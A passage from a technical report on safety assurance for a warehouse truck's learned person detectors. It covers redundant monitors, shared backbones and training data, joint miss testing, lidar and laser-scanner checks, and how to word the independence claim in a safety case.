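The engineer can also test several existing monitors with the primary model and keep the best, instead of changing a monitor. Nagao and Machida do this in their work on N-version object detection, where they rank pairs of detectors by coverage, the average share of objects that at least one detector gets right.

They also compared coverage with the accuracy of each group of three detectors under different rules for combining outputs. Coverage correlated fairly well with accuracy (0.72) when the system kept every box that any detector reported, which is the truck's rule. Certainty, the share that all the detectors get right, barely correlated with accuracy under that rule (0.12).

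High coverage doesn't prove that two detectors complement each other. The detector FCOS was in six of the seven pairs with the highest coverage, and its partners had very different designs. This is probably because FCOS made few errors on these images, so almost any pair that included it would have had high coverage. Such a pair is still the right choice if the goal is fewer joint misses, but its high coverage isn't evidence that the two detectors' errors are independent.

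Nagao and Machida also suggest choosing as a third detector the one with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the existing two. They illustrate this with FCOS and SSD, their best pair. In each table cell, the first number is for the candidate paired with FCOS and the second is for the candidate paired with SSD.

| Third detector | Certainty in pairs | Coverage in pairs | Coverage of all three |
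|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.712, 0.675 | 0.917, 0.910 | 0.947 |
| YOLOv11n | 0.721, 0.715 | 0.928, 0.858 | 0.941 |
| RetinaNet | 0.749, 0.711 | 0.913, 0.891 | 0.940 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.707, 0.702 | 0.920, 0.842 | 0.937 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.729, 0.725 | 0.922, 0.847 | 0.934 |

RT-DETR has the lowest certainty averaged over the two pairs and gives the best group of three, as the rule predicts. But YOLOv5n has the second-lowest certainty and gives the fourth-best group. Ranking by the average coverage of the two pairs also puts RT-DETR first and orders the others more accurately. Low certainty is an unreliable guide because frequent errors alone can lower it. With only a few candidates, the engineer can skip these rules and count the joint misses of every combination, since running another detector on labelled images requires few resources.

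The more monitors the engineer tests, the more likely it is that the best result was lucky. Suppose the engineer tests the primary model with 20 monitors, and every pair has a true joint miss rate of 2 in 10,000, twice the truck's allowance. In a test of 30,000 people, a pair will jointly miss 6 on average. If the pairs' results vary independently, the best pair will jointly miss only about 2, and the engineer will conclude that it meets the allowance of 3.

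The test that permits no joint misses has the same weakness. A pair exactly at the allowance has a 5% chance of passing with 30,000 people. With 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%, though somewhat lower in practice because the pairs share the primary model and the test images.

The solution is to choose the monitor on one set of people and confirm it on a separate set. If the engineer can't get a second set, a simple correction for 20 candidates is to require about 60,000 people without a joint miss instead of 30,000. Nagao and Machida chose and scored their pairs on the same 2,000 simulated scenes. Their two best pairs had coverage of 0.9294 and 0.9284, a difference too small to show which is better without an estimate of the uncertainty.

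### Running one model on altered images

Running the same model more than once on slightly different inputs is a form of redundancy that takes fewer resources. Safety-critical computers have long run a calculation two or three times and compared the results bit by bit, so that a mismatch reveals a fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* adapts this to AI by comparing the meaning of the outputs. Two runs of a detector agree if both report a person with enough confidence, even if their scores differ slightly. Because the outputs don't have to match exactly, the software can alter each image, for example by adding a little random noise, in a way that changes the calculations but shouldn't change the right answer.

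The method is meant to address both random hardware faults and model inaccuracies. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) offers software of this kind and claims in *Safexplain* that it addresses both problems. BSC's *Safexplain DIVRED* describes a second tool, which creates the variation by transforming the images.

The claim about hardware is plausible because altered images lead to different intermediate numbers, so a damaged circuit is less likely to corrupt both runs in the same way. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* applies a similar idea to automated vehicles with DiverseAV, which sends alternate portions of the sensor data to two copies of the driving software. Successive camera images show nearly the same scene, so the two copies should make nearly the same decisions. DiverseAV targets only random hardware faults, not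 the model's own errors.

For model errors, the benefit of a second run depends on how close the model came to the right answer. If a detector with a threshold of 0.50 scores a worker at 0.48, a little noise may lift one run's score above the threshold. If it scores the worker at 0.03, both runs will almost certainly miss them.

| Cause of the error | One model, two altered images | Two models with different origins |
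|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | The runs will usually differ | The models will usually differ |
| Score just below the threshold | One run may find the person | One model may find the person |
| Posture missing from the training images | Both runs miss | Both miss if both sets lack the posture |
| Wrong training labels | Both runs repeat the error | Both repeat it if they share the labels |

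Different camera positions alter the image more than noise does. Nagao and Machida ran one YOLOv8 detector on up to five camera views, and coverage rose from 0.806 with one view to 0.845 with two and 0.903 with five. Adding a second, different detector to a single view raised coverage to 0.904, about as much as adding four cameras did, although the comparison is biased against the extra cameras because the researchers scored every view against the central one. The truck already has two camera positions, so its engineer would gain little from adding noise to the images except better detection of hardware faults.

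### Methods aimed at the standards' independence requirement

No known published method makes two vision models that share a public dataset or feature extractor meet a safety standard's independence requirement. The nearest proposal deals with different sensors. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with a separate encoder, or feature extractor, for each type of input, such as camera images and lidar. The encoders' outputs are combined into a shared set of features, which other parts of the network use to produce results such as object positions or driving commands. If one sensor fails, the others should still supply enough information for degraded but acceptable driving.

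Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to redundant subsystems in ISO 26262 and treat the step that merges the features as a kind of built-in vote. The comparison is incomplete because everything after the merge is a single network, and a systematic error there defeats every sensor at once. In their suggested implementation, the paths meet even earlier. Software projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, fills in the gaps to make a depth image, aligns this with the camera image, and passes the fused data through one standard vision network. They count compatibility with existing pretrained models as an advantage, but a pretrained model would give both sensor paths a common origin.

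The proposal has no experiments and leaves how to verify that the features are independent to future work. An assessor couldn't give credit for two channels on this basis. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that if one network processes all the sensors together, engineers have to test the whole system directly, because it has no separate subsystems whose failure rates they could combine.

The truck's engineer therefore has no ready-made procedure to cite. The engineer can use the remedies above to make two detectors less dependent, and the joint test to check whether the dependence has fallen enough.

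### An order of preference for the truck

The steps below with the best evidence and lowest cost come first, except that free-space monitoring ranks above cheaper steps because it directly addresses the confusion between workers and goods.

| Order | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shortlist monitors whose backbones differ from the primary model's in pretraining images and objective | Experiments on image classifiers; untested on person detectors that rarely fail |
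| 2 | Run the shortlist on the same people, keep the monitor with the fewest joint misses, and confirm it on new people | Simulator results show large differences between pairs; the need for new people follows from statistics |
| 3 | Train the monitor on new photographs of the conditions in which both detectors fail | Experiments on correcting bias in single models; the effect on joint misses is a judgement |
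| 4 | Replace the monitor's task with free-space segmentation, on a different backbone | Engineering judgement |
| 5 | Relabel the shared photographs with a second team and different rules | Engineering judgement |
| 6 | Give extra weight in the monitor's training to people the primary model misses | Small gains on handwritten letters |
| 7 | Train the monitor from scratch | Small networks without a pretrained backbone still had strongly correlated errors |

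The engineer doesn't need to take all seven steps. They can run a new joint test after each change and stop once the pair has at most 10 joint misses in 100,000. Using altered inputs alongside any of these steps can protect against hardware faults, but the engineer shouldn't count it towards the reduction in shared blind spots.

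## Choosing a monitor of a different kind

Most steps in that order of preference leave the truck with two learned person detectors that work from camera images. The engineer can also choose a monitor that checks something else, uses another sensor or has no learned parts. Such a monitor usually shares less with the primary model, but it may be unable to recognise a person.

| Monitor | What it can share with the primary model | What it can detect |
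|---|---|---|
| Input monitor on the same camera | The image, the training set and possibly the backbone | Images unlike the training images |
| Learned detector on lidar or radar | Recorded scenes, labels and possibly the network that merges the sensors | People |
| Geometric check on lidar | Line of sight, weather and mounting | Any object tall enough for its distance |
| Safety laser scanner | Line of sight, weather and mounting | Anything that crosses one flat plane at short range |

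### Input monitors built on foundation models

Keser and colleagues build their input monitors on vision foundation models, backbones pretrained on very large, varied datasets to suit many tasks. The backbone represents each image as a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers, called features, which act as the coordinates of a point. The monitor estimates how densely the points from the training images lie around a new image's point, and raises an alarm if the density is too low.

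One way to do this is with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training points as K overlapping bell curves:

p(f) = Σ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Cₖ)

Here f is the list of features for an image, and πₖ, μₖ and Cₖ are the weight, centre and spread of curve k. A low p(f) means that few training images had similar features. A normalizing flow is more flexible. It trains a reversible function g that moves the points until they form a single standard bell curve, which gives the density

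p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) × |det J(f)|

The last factor corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f.

The January 2025 preprint compares four such methods, and the version Keser and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference that November compares five. In the preprint, the researchers fitted each monitor to street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and set a threshold that 95% of new Cityscapes images passed. The table shows the resulting miss rates, meaning the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. All three monitors use normalizing flows.

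| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects lying on the road | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Objects that software painted into the scene | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Denser artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

Grounding DINO, a public object detector that takes text prompts, did best overall. It worked well when the whole image changed a lot and less well when the change was subtle. For example, it caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of the images of real rain, which had no drops on the lens.

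Each of these monitors also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary images. At 20 frames a second, that averages one false alarm a second. The truck could wait for several alarms in a row before it brakes, but then it would react later.

The researchers also tested whether the monitor picks out images on which another model makes more errors. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel, ran them on photographs of Indian roads, and discarded the least familiar images. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4% when they kept only the most familiar quarter. The monitor had therefore found riskier images, but many errors remained in the familiar ones. Rejecting three-quarters of the images would also make a truck useless if it had to stop for each one.

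### When the primary model uses the same backbone

None of those three networks shared a backbone with the monitor, so the test does not show what happens when one does. That could easily happen on the truck, since a supplier can also build a person detector on Grounding DINO or CLIP.

If a frozen backbone produces the same features f for a kneeling worker and a wrapped pallet, the estimated density p(f) is also the same for both, so no density model or threshold can separate them. Since pallets are common in the training images, the monitor accepts the worker as a familiar input while the primary model classifies the worker as goods. The problem is smaller if the primary model's supplier has retrained the backbone's weights, because the primary model's features then differ from the monitor's.

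Sharing a backbone does less harm when the features change. Thick fog may move an image's features far from all the training points, which makes the primary model fail but also triggers the alarm. The benchmark results for fog and snow are therefore poor evidence of whether the monitor would catch a shared blind spot, which the features do not encode at all.

Some older methods in the benchmark come close to the extreme case because they take their features directly from the network they monitor. One of these, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, missed 78% of the images with real objects on the road and 88% of those with denser fog. A monitor that used a separate CLIP backbone of similar size and a Gaussian mixture missed 36% and 47%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the backbones, because the separate backbone had also learned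 from more varied images and the scoring methods differed. A monitor that depends on the primary model is also not always worse, since another older method, which analyses the monitored network's gradients, missed only 6% of the foggy images.

### Familiar images that the primary model misreads

A separate backbone cannot help an input monitor catch errors on familiar images. In the joint test, the truck's primary model missed 100 people in 100,000, and 30 of them were upright, visible and well lit. An input monitor would not be expected to flag these 30. Even if it flagged the other 70, the truck would fail to brake for 30 people, three times its allowance. If the monitor missed 16% of the 70, the miss rate for real objects on the road, the total would be about 41, almost the same as with the second detector.

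Using the input monitor alongside the second detector looks better. Both detectors missed 2 upright, well-lit people and 38 others. If the input monitor also missed those 2 and 16% of the others, all three would miss about 8 people, just within the allowance of 10.

But that calculation assumes the monitor's misses among the 38 are unrelated to the reasons the detectors missed them. If all three components had the same backbone, the total could stay close to 40. The 16% may also be optimistic, because the monitor summarises a whole image and a small kneeling figure may barely change the summary. The engineer should run the monitor on the 40 joint misses before claiming any credit for it.

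### Different views and different sensors

A detector that uses a different sensor can still look for people, and it may get useful data where the camera does not. Lidar, for example, measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it works in a dark aisle.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors with 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional handwritten digits. They made five versions of the set by rotating the digits to different angles, flattened each into ordinary images, and trained one network on each. The average ρ was about 0.25, well below the 0.67 for five networks that all received the same images of letters.

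The different views also made redundancy much more useful. On the letters, all five networks failed together a little under half as often as a single network did. On the digits, a single network was wrong on about 25% of images, while all five were wrong together on about 3%. That is still far above the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. Training the networks together with a penalty for shared errors gave no further benefit.

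A ρ of 0.25 would still be too high for the truck, where the limit is about 0.1 if each detector misses 1 person in 1,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically far more than five views of one digit do. Real sensors might therefore have a lower ρ. But ρ might also be higher, since the experiment had no weather, dirt or obstructions to affect several sensors at once. The researchers conclude only that nobody should assume errors are independent just because the data come from different sources.

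The truck's engineer can list likely common causes of failure for a camera and a lidar. A rack that hides a worker from the camera also blocks a lidar mounted beside it, and thick dust scatters both visible light and laser pulses. If both detectors are learned, they can also share training errors. If annotators mark people in camera images and software copies the boxes into the lidar data, anyone the annotators miss is unlabeled in both training sets. If the supplier recorded both sensors on the same drives, both training sets lack the same postures.

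The joint test works for this pair with little change. It measures the effect of all these causes together, whereas an argument from physics covers only some of them.

### Whether fusion brings back a common cause

The benefit of a second sensor depends on the stage at which the truck combines the data. In the safest arrangement, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the truck brakes if either one detects a person. The multi-encoder network proposed by Kirchner and colleagues in 2026 has a separate encoder for each sensor, but one shared network interprets the merged features.

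Suppose the camera encoder loses the information about a person with probability p₁ and the lidar encoder does so independently with probability p₂. If the shared network misses a further share q of people whose features were adequate, the whole system misses about

P(miss) ≈ p₁p₂ + q

If each encoder loses 1 person in 1,000 and the shared network misses 1 in 10,000, the system misses about 101 people in a million. The shared network causes 100 of these misses, so adding a radar encoder would hardly help. Fusion of this kind reintroduces a common cause of failure, and the shared network's miss rate, q, limits how safe the system can be.

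Fused features can still make a good primary model, but they should not replace a separate monitor unless the engineer has measured q.

### Laser scanners and geometric checks

A monitor with no learned parts shares no training images, labels or pretrained weights with the primary model. Many warehouse trucks already carry one, a safety laser scanner. It sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane close to the floor and stops the truck if anything enters a set area ahead. A kneeling worker in a hooded coat interrupts the beam just as a standing one does.

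The scanner does not detect anything above its plane, such as a person leaning out of a rack. Its protective area usually reaches only a few metres, which limits the truck's speed. It also cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet, so the engineer has to relax it at collection points, as with free-space segmentation.

A lidar that scans at several heights can do more. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design called Perception Simplex, which pairs a learned driving system with a simple check that engineers can verify. The check groups lidar points into obstacles by their geometry. If the learned system misses a dangerous obstacle, the check overrides it and brakes to a stop. The check is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

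y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The formula gives the greatest distance at which detection is certain, and therefore a safe maximum speed.

For example, suppose k is 0.05 and b is 0.1 metres. The check is certain to detect a kneeling worker 0.9 metres high from 16 metres away, but it is certain to detect a person lying on the floor, 0.3 metres high, only from 4 metres. If the lidar scans twice a second and the truck brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs up to 3 metres to stop when travelling at 2 metres per second, and up to 6 metres at 3 metres per second. It is therefore sure to stop in time for the person on the floor at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

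This guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the check stays within its verified conditions, and obstacles do not move. Bansal and colleagues note that it also holds for obstacles moving away from the vehicle, but they leave people or vehicles crossing the vehicle's path as an open problem. This is the most serious limit for the truck, because workers walk out from between racks.

The lidar check's failures may not be statistically independent of the primary model's, even though the two share no training data. People who are kneeling or lying down are rare in photographs, which makes them hard for the primary model to detect. They are also low to the ground, which shortens the distance at which the lidar check is certain to work. This alone can cause both to miss the same people.

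### False alarms and the Simplex independence rule

Bansal and colleagues tested Perception Simplex in the CARLA simulator. They imitated a missed detection by recording the learned system's commands on an empty road and replaying them with a parked obstacle in the way. The car hit the obstacle in every run without the lidar check and in none with it. But when the obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane, the check often made the car brake needlessly, and the car finished its route in only 1 of 10 runs.

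The researchers' own design, Synergistic Simplex, lets the lidar check use the learned system's lane boundaries. The check brakes for obstacles in the car's lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next lane. With this design, the car finished 7 of 10 runs, still without a collision. Because the researchers forced the learned system to fail, these runs test whether the override works, not how often the learned system and the lidar check would miss the same obstacle.

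Safety designs normally keep learned outputs out of the verified check, but Bansal and colleagues allow some, using a graph of the system to decide which. An arrow in the graph means that a fault in one function can spread to another, and the check must not use any function upstream of the detector it monitors. Suppose a fault in an upstream function has already made the detector fail. If the fault spreads to the check with probability f₃, and the detector's error spreads to the vehicle's action with probability f₁, the vehicle acts on the error with probability f₁f₃, compared with zero if the check does not use that function.

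This rule would stop a monitor from reading features that the primary model's backbone computes. But the graph covers only faults that spread while the system runs. If two detectors each run their own copy of one public backbone, they have the same blind spots but no arrow connects them, so the truck's two original detectors would pass the test.

The lane boundaries in the experiment raise a similar doubt, because one end-to-end network produced both them and the obstacle detections. Bansal and colleagues treat the two outputs as independent because neither feeds into the other, and they assume that the lane boundaries are correct. If one weakness in the network affected both outputs, the network could miss an obstacle and misplace the lane, and the check would release the throttle when it should brake. The safety proof does not cover this case, since it applies only when obstacle detection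 alone has failed.

A laser scanner or lidar check is the best candidate for the truck's monitor in aisles, where almost any object in the truck's path is a reason to stop. Near collection points, the truck also needs either a second detector for people or a very low speed.

### A SIL 3 calculation for freight trains

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) show how much a safety calculation can depend on whether errors are independent. They analyse obstacle detection for unstaffed freight trains running on open track at up to 120 km/h. The target is SIL 3, which they take to allow one undetected obstacle in 10 million hours.

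Their design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and each has its own camera. The train continues at full speed only if all three modules report a clear track. They calculate the hazard rate as follows:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so both channels in a module miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them.
2. All three modules miss 0.0016³ of them, or about 4 in a billion.
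3. An obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, which gives 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 0.34 undetected obstacles per billion hours.

This is almost 300 times better than the target, although the system uses only cameras. The 4% is an assumption. Peleska and colleagues report that published error rates for both kinds of channel were at least 2%.

The first row of the table is their result. The other rows apply the same arithmetic to cases in which some failures coincide.

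| Assumption | Undetected obstacles per billion hours (target: 100) |
|---|---|
| All six channels fail independently | 0.34 |
| The three neural networks always fail together; the conventional programs fail independently | About 210 |
| 1% of each module's misses also defeat the other two modules | About 1,300 |
| The three networks always fail together, and so do the three conventional programs | About 133,000 |

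The second row describes three networks with one decisive backbone. Adding three independent conventional programs would still leave the system short of the target by a factor of two. The system meets the target only if the other two modules both fail on at most about 1 in 1,300 of the cases that a module misses.

The calculation allows more dependence inside a module, where the two channels could have a ρ of up to about 0.23 if the modules were independent of one another. Independence between modules therefore matters most, but it has the least support. Peleska and colleagues say in a footnote that the modules are differently trained and use diverse recognition software, but they propose no test to compare the modules.

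The researchers give more detailed support for independence between channels within a module. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other. The main remaining common cause of failure is bad weather, and the researchers expect at least one channel to detect that fog or snow has spoiled its images and report a fault.

The safety analysis proposes a statistical test for the remaining question, whether the two channels judge images in similar ways. An algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a χ² test checks whether the two sets of marked pixels are independent. If the sets are not independent, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. The analysis reports no result from this test.

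A favourable result would not justify multiplying the miss rates. The conventional program might rely on an obstacle's edges and the network on its surface texture, so that they mark different pixels. Both could still miss a grey sheet of metal in dim light, because it has faint edges and little texture. The test could also reject a good pair, because two channels that correctly detect an obstacle should both mark pixels on it, which makes the marked pixels dependent. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would give the joint miss rate directly.

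Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. For the errors that remain in a trained network, they turn to ISO 21448 and to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. They also suggest adding modules with radar, lidar or infrared sensors, which would give a better physical basis for claiming that the modules are independent.

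Testing the complete system would avoid the assumption but require a very large test. At two obstacles a day, the target allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss, or roughly 3,400 years of normal operation for one train.

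## Writing and assessing the independence claim

The truck's engineer can test the complete pair of detectors, whereas testing all of the freight train's channels together would take 3,400 years of running. The truck is allowed 1 joint miss in 10,000 people, and a test of 100,000 people is large enough to check this. The engineer can therefore base the safety claim on a count of joint misses, without having to assert that the two detectors are independent.

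### Wording the claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS, a method for building a safety case around a learned component. They draw the argument as a diagram that splits a main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The diagram also records the assumptions and operating conditions under which the claims hold.

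For the truck, the main claim could read:

> In the dry-goods aisles of this warehouse, at speeds of up to 2 metres per second, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people who enter the truck's path are missed by both detector versions, P3 and M5, with 95% confidence.

The aisles and the speed are part of the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for. A cold store where everyone wears a hood is outside that domain, so the claim does not support driving there. The version numbers limit the claim to two particular sets of weights. The engineer also has to define "miss", for example as a failure to report the person early enough for the truck to stop.

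Four smaller claims support the main one:

1. The upper bound from the joint test is below 1 in 10,000.
2. The people in the test represent those in the aisles, including the share who kneel or crouch.
3. The encounters are separate enough to count as independent cases.
4. The truck runs the same detector versions, thresholds and cameras as the test did.

A fifth claim, that someone enters the truck's path at most once every 100 hours on average, makes the result comparable with SIL 2's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours.

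"The monitor is independent of the primary model" would be a much weaker claim, despite sounding stronger, because it is false for this pair and gives the assessor no number to check.

### The dependent failure analysis

The engineer fills in the table below before the joint test because it shows which conditions the test must include. The entries are invented and describe the original pair. Applying the first six remedies produces a revised pair, and adding the scanner is optional.

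| Possible common cause | What the detectors share | How the engineer checked | How it could cause joint misses | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Public photographs of people | Compared data lists, then searched for near-duplicates | Hardly any examples of people kneeling | Train the monitor on new staged photographs | The primary model still lacks those examples |
| Labels | One set of boxes for those photographs | Had a second team relabel 2,000 at random | People without boxes count as background | Correct the boxes in the monitor's training set | People whom both teams overlooked |
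| Data filters | A filter that removed dark web images before pretraining | Read the backbone's published description | Few examples of people in dim aisles | Move the monitor to a backbone with another filter | The new backbone's developer discloses only part of its filter |
| Backbone weights | One public network | Compared the weights layer by layer | Similar features for a kneeling worker and a wrapped pallet | Choose a backbone with different pretraining images and objective | Some web photographs probably occur in both pretraining sets |
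| Training code | One public training program with default settings | Compared configuration files | The program discards small boxes, so neither detector learns from distant people | Change the setting and retrain the monitor | Undiscovered bugs in the program |
| Test set | One public benchmark, which both suppliers used for tuning | Obtained signed declarations | Both keep errors that the benchmark does not penalise | Use new recordings for the final test | Conditions missing from the new recordings |
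| Sensor | Two cameras of the same type | Inspected the mounts and filmed in glare and darkness | Glare, or a rack that blocks both views | Add a laser scanner | People above the scanner's plane |

Shared training code is easy to overlook as a source of common errors because it contains no images. If two suppliers use code that discards small bounding boxes by default, their detectors can both miss distant people, even if the suppliers trained them on entirely different images.

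A common cause can matter even when it barely affects either detector alone. Werling and colleagues keep a weak influence in BMW's risk model if it acts on several redundant channels. They also look for influences that affect both perception and other parts of the vehicle. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance, so a model that treats the two as unrelated can underestimate the risk. If the truck drove from a cold store into a warm hall, condensation might fog both lenses and make the wheels slip at the same time.

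The last column should have an entry in every row, since no remedy removes a common cause completely. The engineer should also use these entries to choose cases for the joint test, which the table does not replace. For example, because the new backbone's filter is partly unknown, the test should include extra cases of people in dim aisles.

### From a count to a bound

The original pair jointly missed 40 people in 100,000. If the true rate were 52 in 100,000, a test of this size would produce 40 or fewer joint misses about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 52 in 100,000, or 5.2 in 10,000. This is more than five times the allowance.

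Suppose a changed backbone and new training data leave 12 joint misses in a fresh test of the same size. The bound falls to about 19 in 100,000, which is still nearly twice the allowance of 10. The claim depends on the bound, so it isn't enough that the count of 12 is close to the allowance. These counts are invented, like all the truck's results.

Multiplying the original detectors' separate miss rates gives 0.001 × 0.0012, or 1.2 in a million. The measured bound for the original pair is more than 400 times higher. If the revised monitor still missed about 120 people on its own, the product would stay at 1.2 in a million, even though joint misses fell from 40 to 12.

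A test of 100,000 people supports the claim only if it contains at most 4 joint misses, which puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 9 in 100,000. Ten joint misses would match the allowance exactly, but the bound would then be about 17 in 100,000. A pair with a true rate of 5 in 100,000 would pass only 44% of the time, while a pair with a true rate of 2 in 100,000 would pass about 95% of the time. The suppliers should therefore aim for a true rate well below the allowance before the engineer pays for the final test.

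These bounds are valid only for independent, representative cases. They use the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events are independent and that their expected number grows in proportion to sample size, as Betschinske and colleagues explain. Repeated footage of a few workers would violate the independence assumption.

Representativeness can conflict with good verification practice. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging and expect it to overrepresent difficult cases. Such data helps find weaknesses, but the simple bound no longer applies to the total once the engineer has weighted each condition by its real frequency. A separate test with a natural mix of people avoids this problem.

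### How much credit to take for the monitor

The SIL 2 limit and the upper bound together determine how often people may enter the truck's path. The table assumes that nothing else on the truck fails dangerously.

| Basis for the claim | Missed people per 100,000 (upper bound) | Shortest acceptable average time between people in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone, 100 misses | 118 | 1,180 hours |
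| Original pair, 40 joint misses | 52 | 520 hours |
| Revised pair, 12 joint misses | 19 | 190 hours |
| Revised pair and laser scanner, 2 joint misses | 6.3 | 63 hours |
| Separate miss rates multiplied | 0.12 (not a valid bound) | 1.2 hours |

People enter this truck's path once every 100 hours, which is too often for the revised pair to be safe enough. Multiplying the two models' error rates, as if their errors were independent, would have made the pair look acceptable even if someone stepped out every 72 minutes.

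Taking credit from the measured bound makes sense if the engineer can test both detectors on representative people and both suppliers will announce every change. The revised pair would qualify if the warehouse used barriers and marked crossings to halve the number of people in the truck's path. The engineer would then also need evidence for the lower number and would have to revise the claim if the warehouse became busier.

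Taking no credit for the monitor is the right choice when there is no joint test, or when a supplier changes its detector without notice. The monitor can stay on the truck and will still detect some people, but the safety calculation assumes the primary model works alone. Under that assumption, people can enter the truck's path no more than about once every 1,200 hours, which in practice requires fences and locked gates.

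The remaining option is to add a different kind of monitor. In the fourth row, a safety laser scanner runs during the same 100,000 encounters, and only two people go undetected by all three devices, both leaning out of racks above the scanner's plane. The engineer counts the cases that all three miss, so this bound doesn't assume the scanner is independent. The claim should exclude collection points, where the truck has to relax the scanner and drive very slowly.

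For this truck, the scanner is the best choice. Reducing joint misses from 12 to 4 with more training might also work, but nobody can predict how many new photographs that would take.

An engineer might also want to use redundancy to justify a lower development grade for each detector. Werling and colleagues did not do this for BMW's car, even though its channels use a camera, a lidar and a radar. ISO 26262 requires each channel to meet the original safety requirement alone, and their channels were too uncertain to do so. They kept the original grade for each channel and used the redundancy only in calculating the failure rate. Two cameras are less diverse than BMW's mix of sensors, so a lower grade for their detectors is hard to justify.

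### What published assurance methods cover

The truck's engineer can borrow much of this argument's structure from published work, but not the part about common origin. None of the four accounts discussed here is known to include a check for shared data or backbones in two redundant models.

The six stages of AMLAS are scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the data stage, developers who reuse an existing dataset must argue that it suits the new purpose. In the training stage, they record each design decision and the reason for it. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a road-sign detector built on model weights from an autonomous truck, almost the same example that Hawkins uses for ISO/PAS 8800. In AMLAS, "independence" means keeping verification separate from development so that test data do not leak into training.

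Each AMLAS case covers one learned component, and redundancy belongs in the safety case for the whole system. Two suppliers could therefore each complete all six stages without anyone comparing their backbones. The engineer can fill this gap with documents AMLAS already requires. The two data logs and two development logs contain most of the information for the dependent failure table. The monitor's list of deployment assumptions can include the primary model's version and backbone, so a change to either triggers a review.

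Hawkins is also one of AMLAS's developers, so the two accounts are not separate evidence of good practice. His account does add a useful document, in which developers must report a component's known weaknesses, and the conditions in which they occur, to the team responsible for the whole system. That team could compare the primary model's list with the monitor's to find conditions that appear on both. The comparison would reveal only weaknesses that both suppliers had found, and two suppliers that tuned on the same benchmark may have missed the same weaknesses.

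*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) is a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, written with the Swedish research institute RISE. The students tried out the standards on a working prototype, which uses a camera to recognise authorised workers and unlock a gate to a dangerous machine. They trained a small network on 1,800 of their own images and reached about 97% accuracy. The prototype has only one model, so the question of a shared backbone does not arise. The students state that it has no redundancy or independent monitoring.

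The thesis uses "independence" in two other senses. One is independence of datasets, which the students measured by checking that no image appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. In their table of requirements, they warn that sets from one environment can still leak information to each other, and they acknowledge that all their images came from the same controlled setting. The other is an "independent control logic", which unlocks the gate if the network is at least 95% confident that it recognises an authorised person. This rule keeps the gate locked when confidence is low, but it still opens the gate if the network mistakes a stranger for an authorised person with high confidence.

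The students aimed to admit at most 1% of unauthorised people. About 30 test images belonged to the class for unknown people and background. Even with no errors on those images, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 10%. Showing that the rate is at most 1% would take roughly 300 independent cases without an error.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, is the account closest to the truck case. It describes a system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. On a deliberately difficult test set, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%. The researchers observe that 0.2518⁹ is below 10⁻⁵, their target for dangerous failures per hour, so combining nine consecutive frames would be enough if the frames were statistically independent.

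The paper states that condition clearly, but its own examples show why it fails. The detector has trouble with people who bend down to tie a shoe or are mostly hidden behind a box. At 20 frames a second, nine frames last less than half a second, so the person will still be tying the shoe in the last one. This makes multiplying probabilities across frames of one video even harder to defend than multiplying them across two detectors. The calculation also compares a probability per person with a rate per hour, which requires knowing how many people approach the robot each hour.

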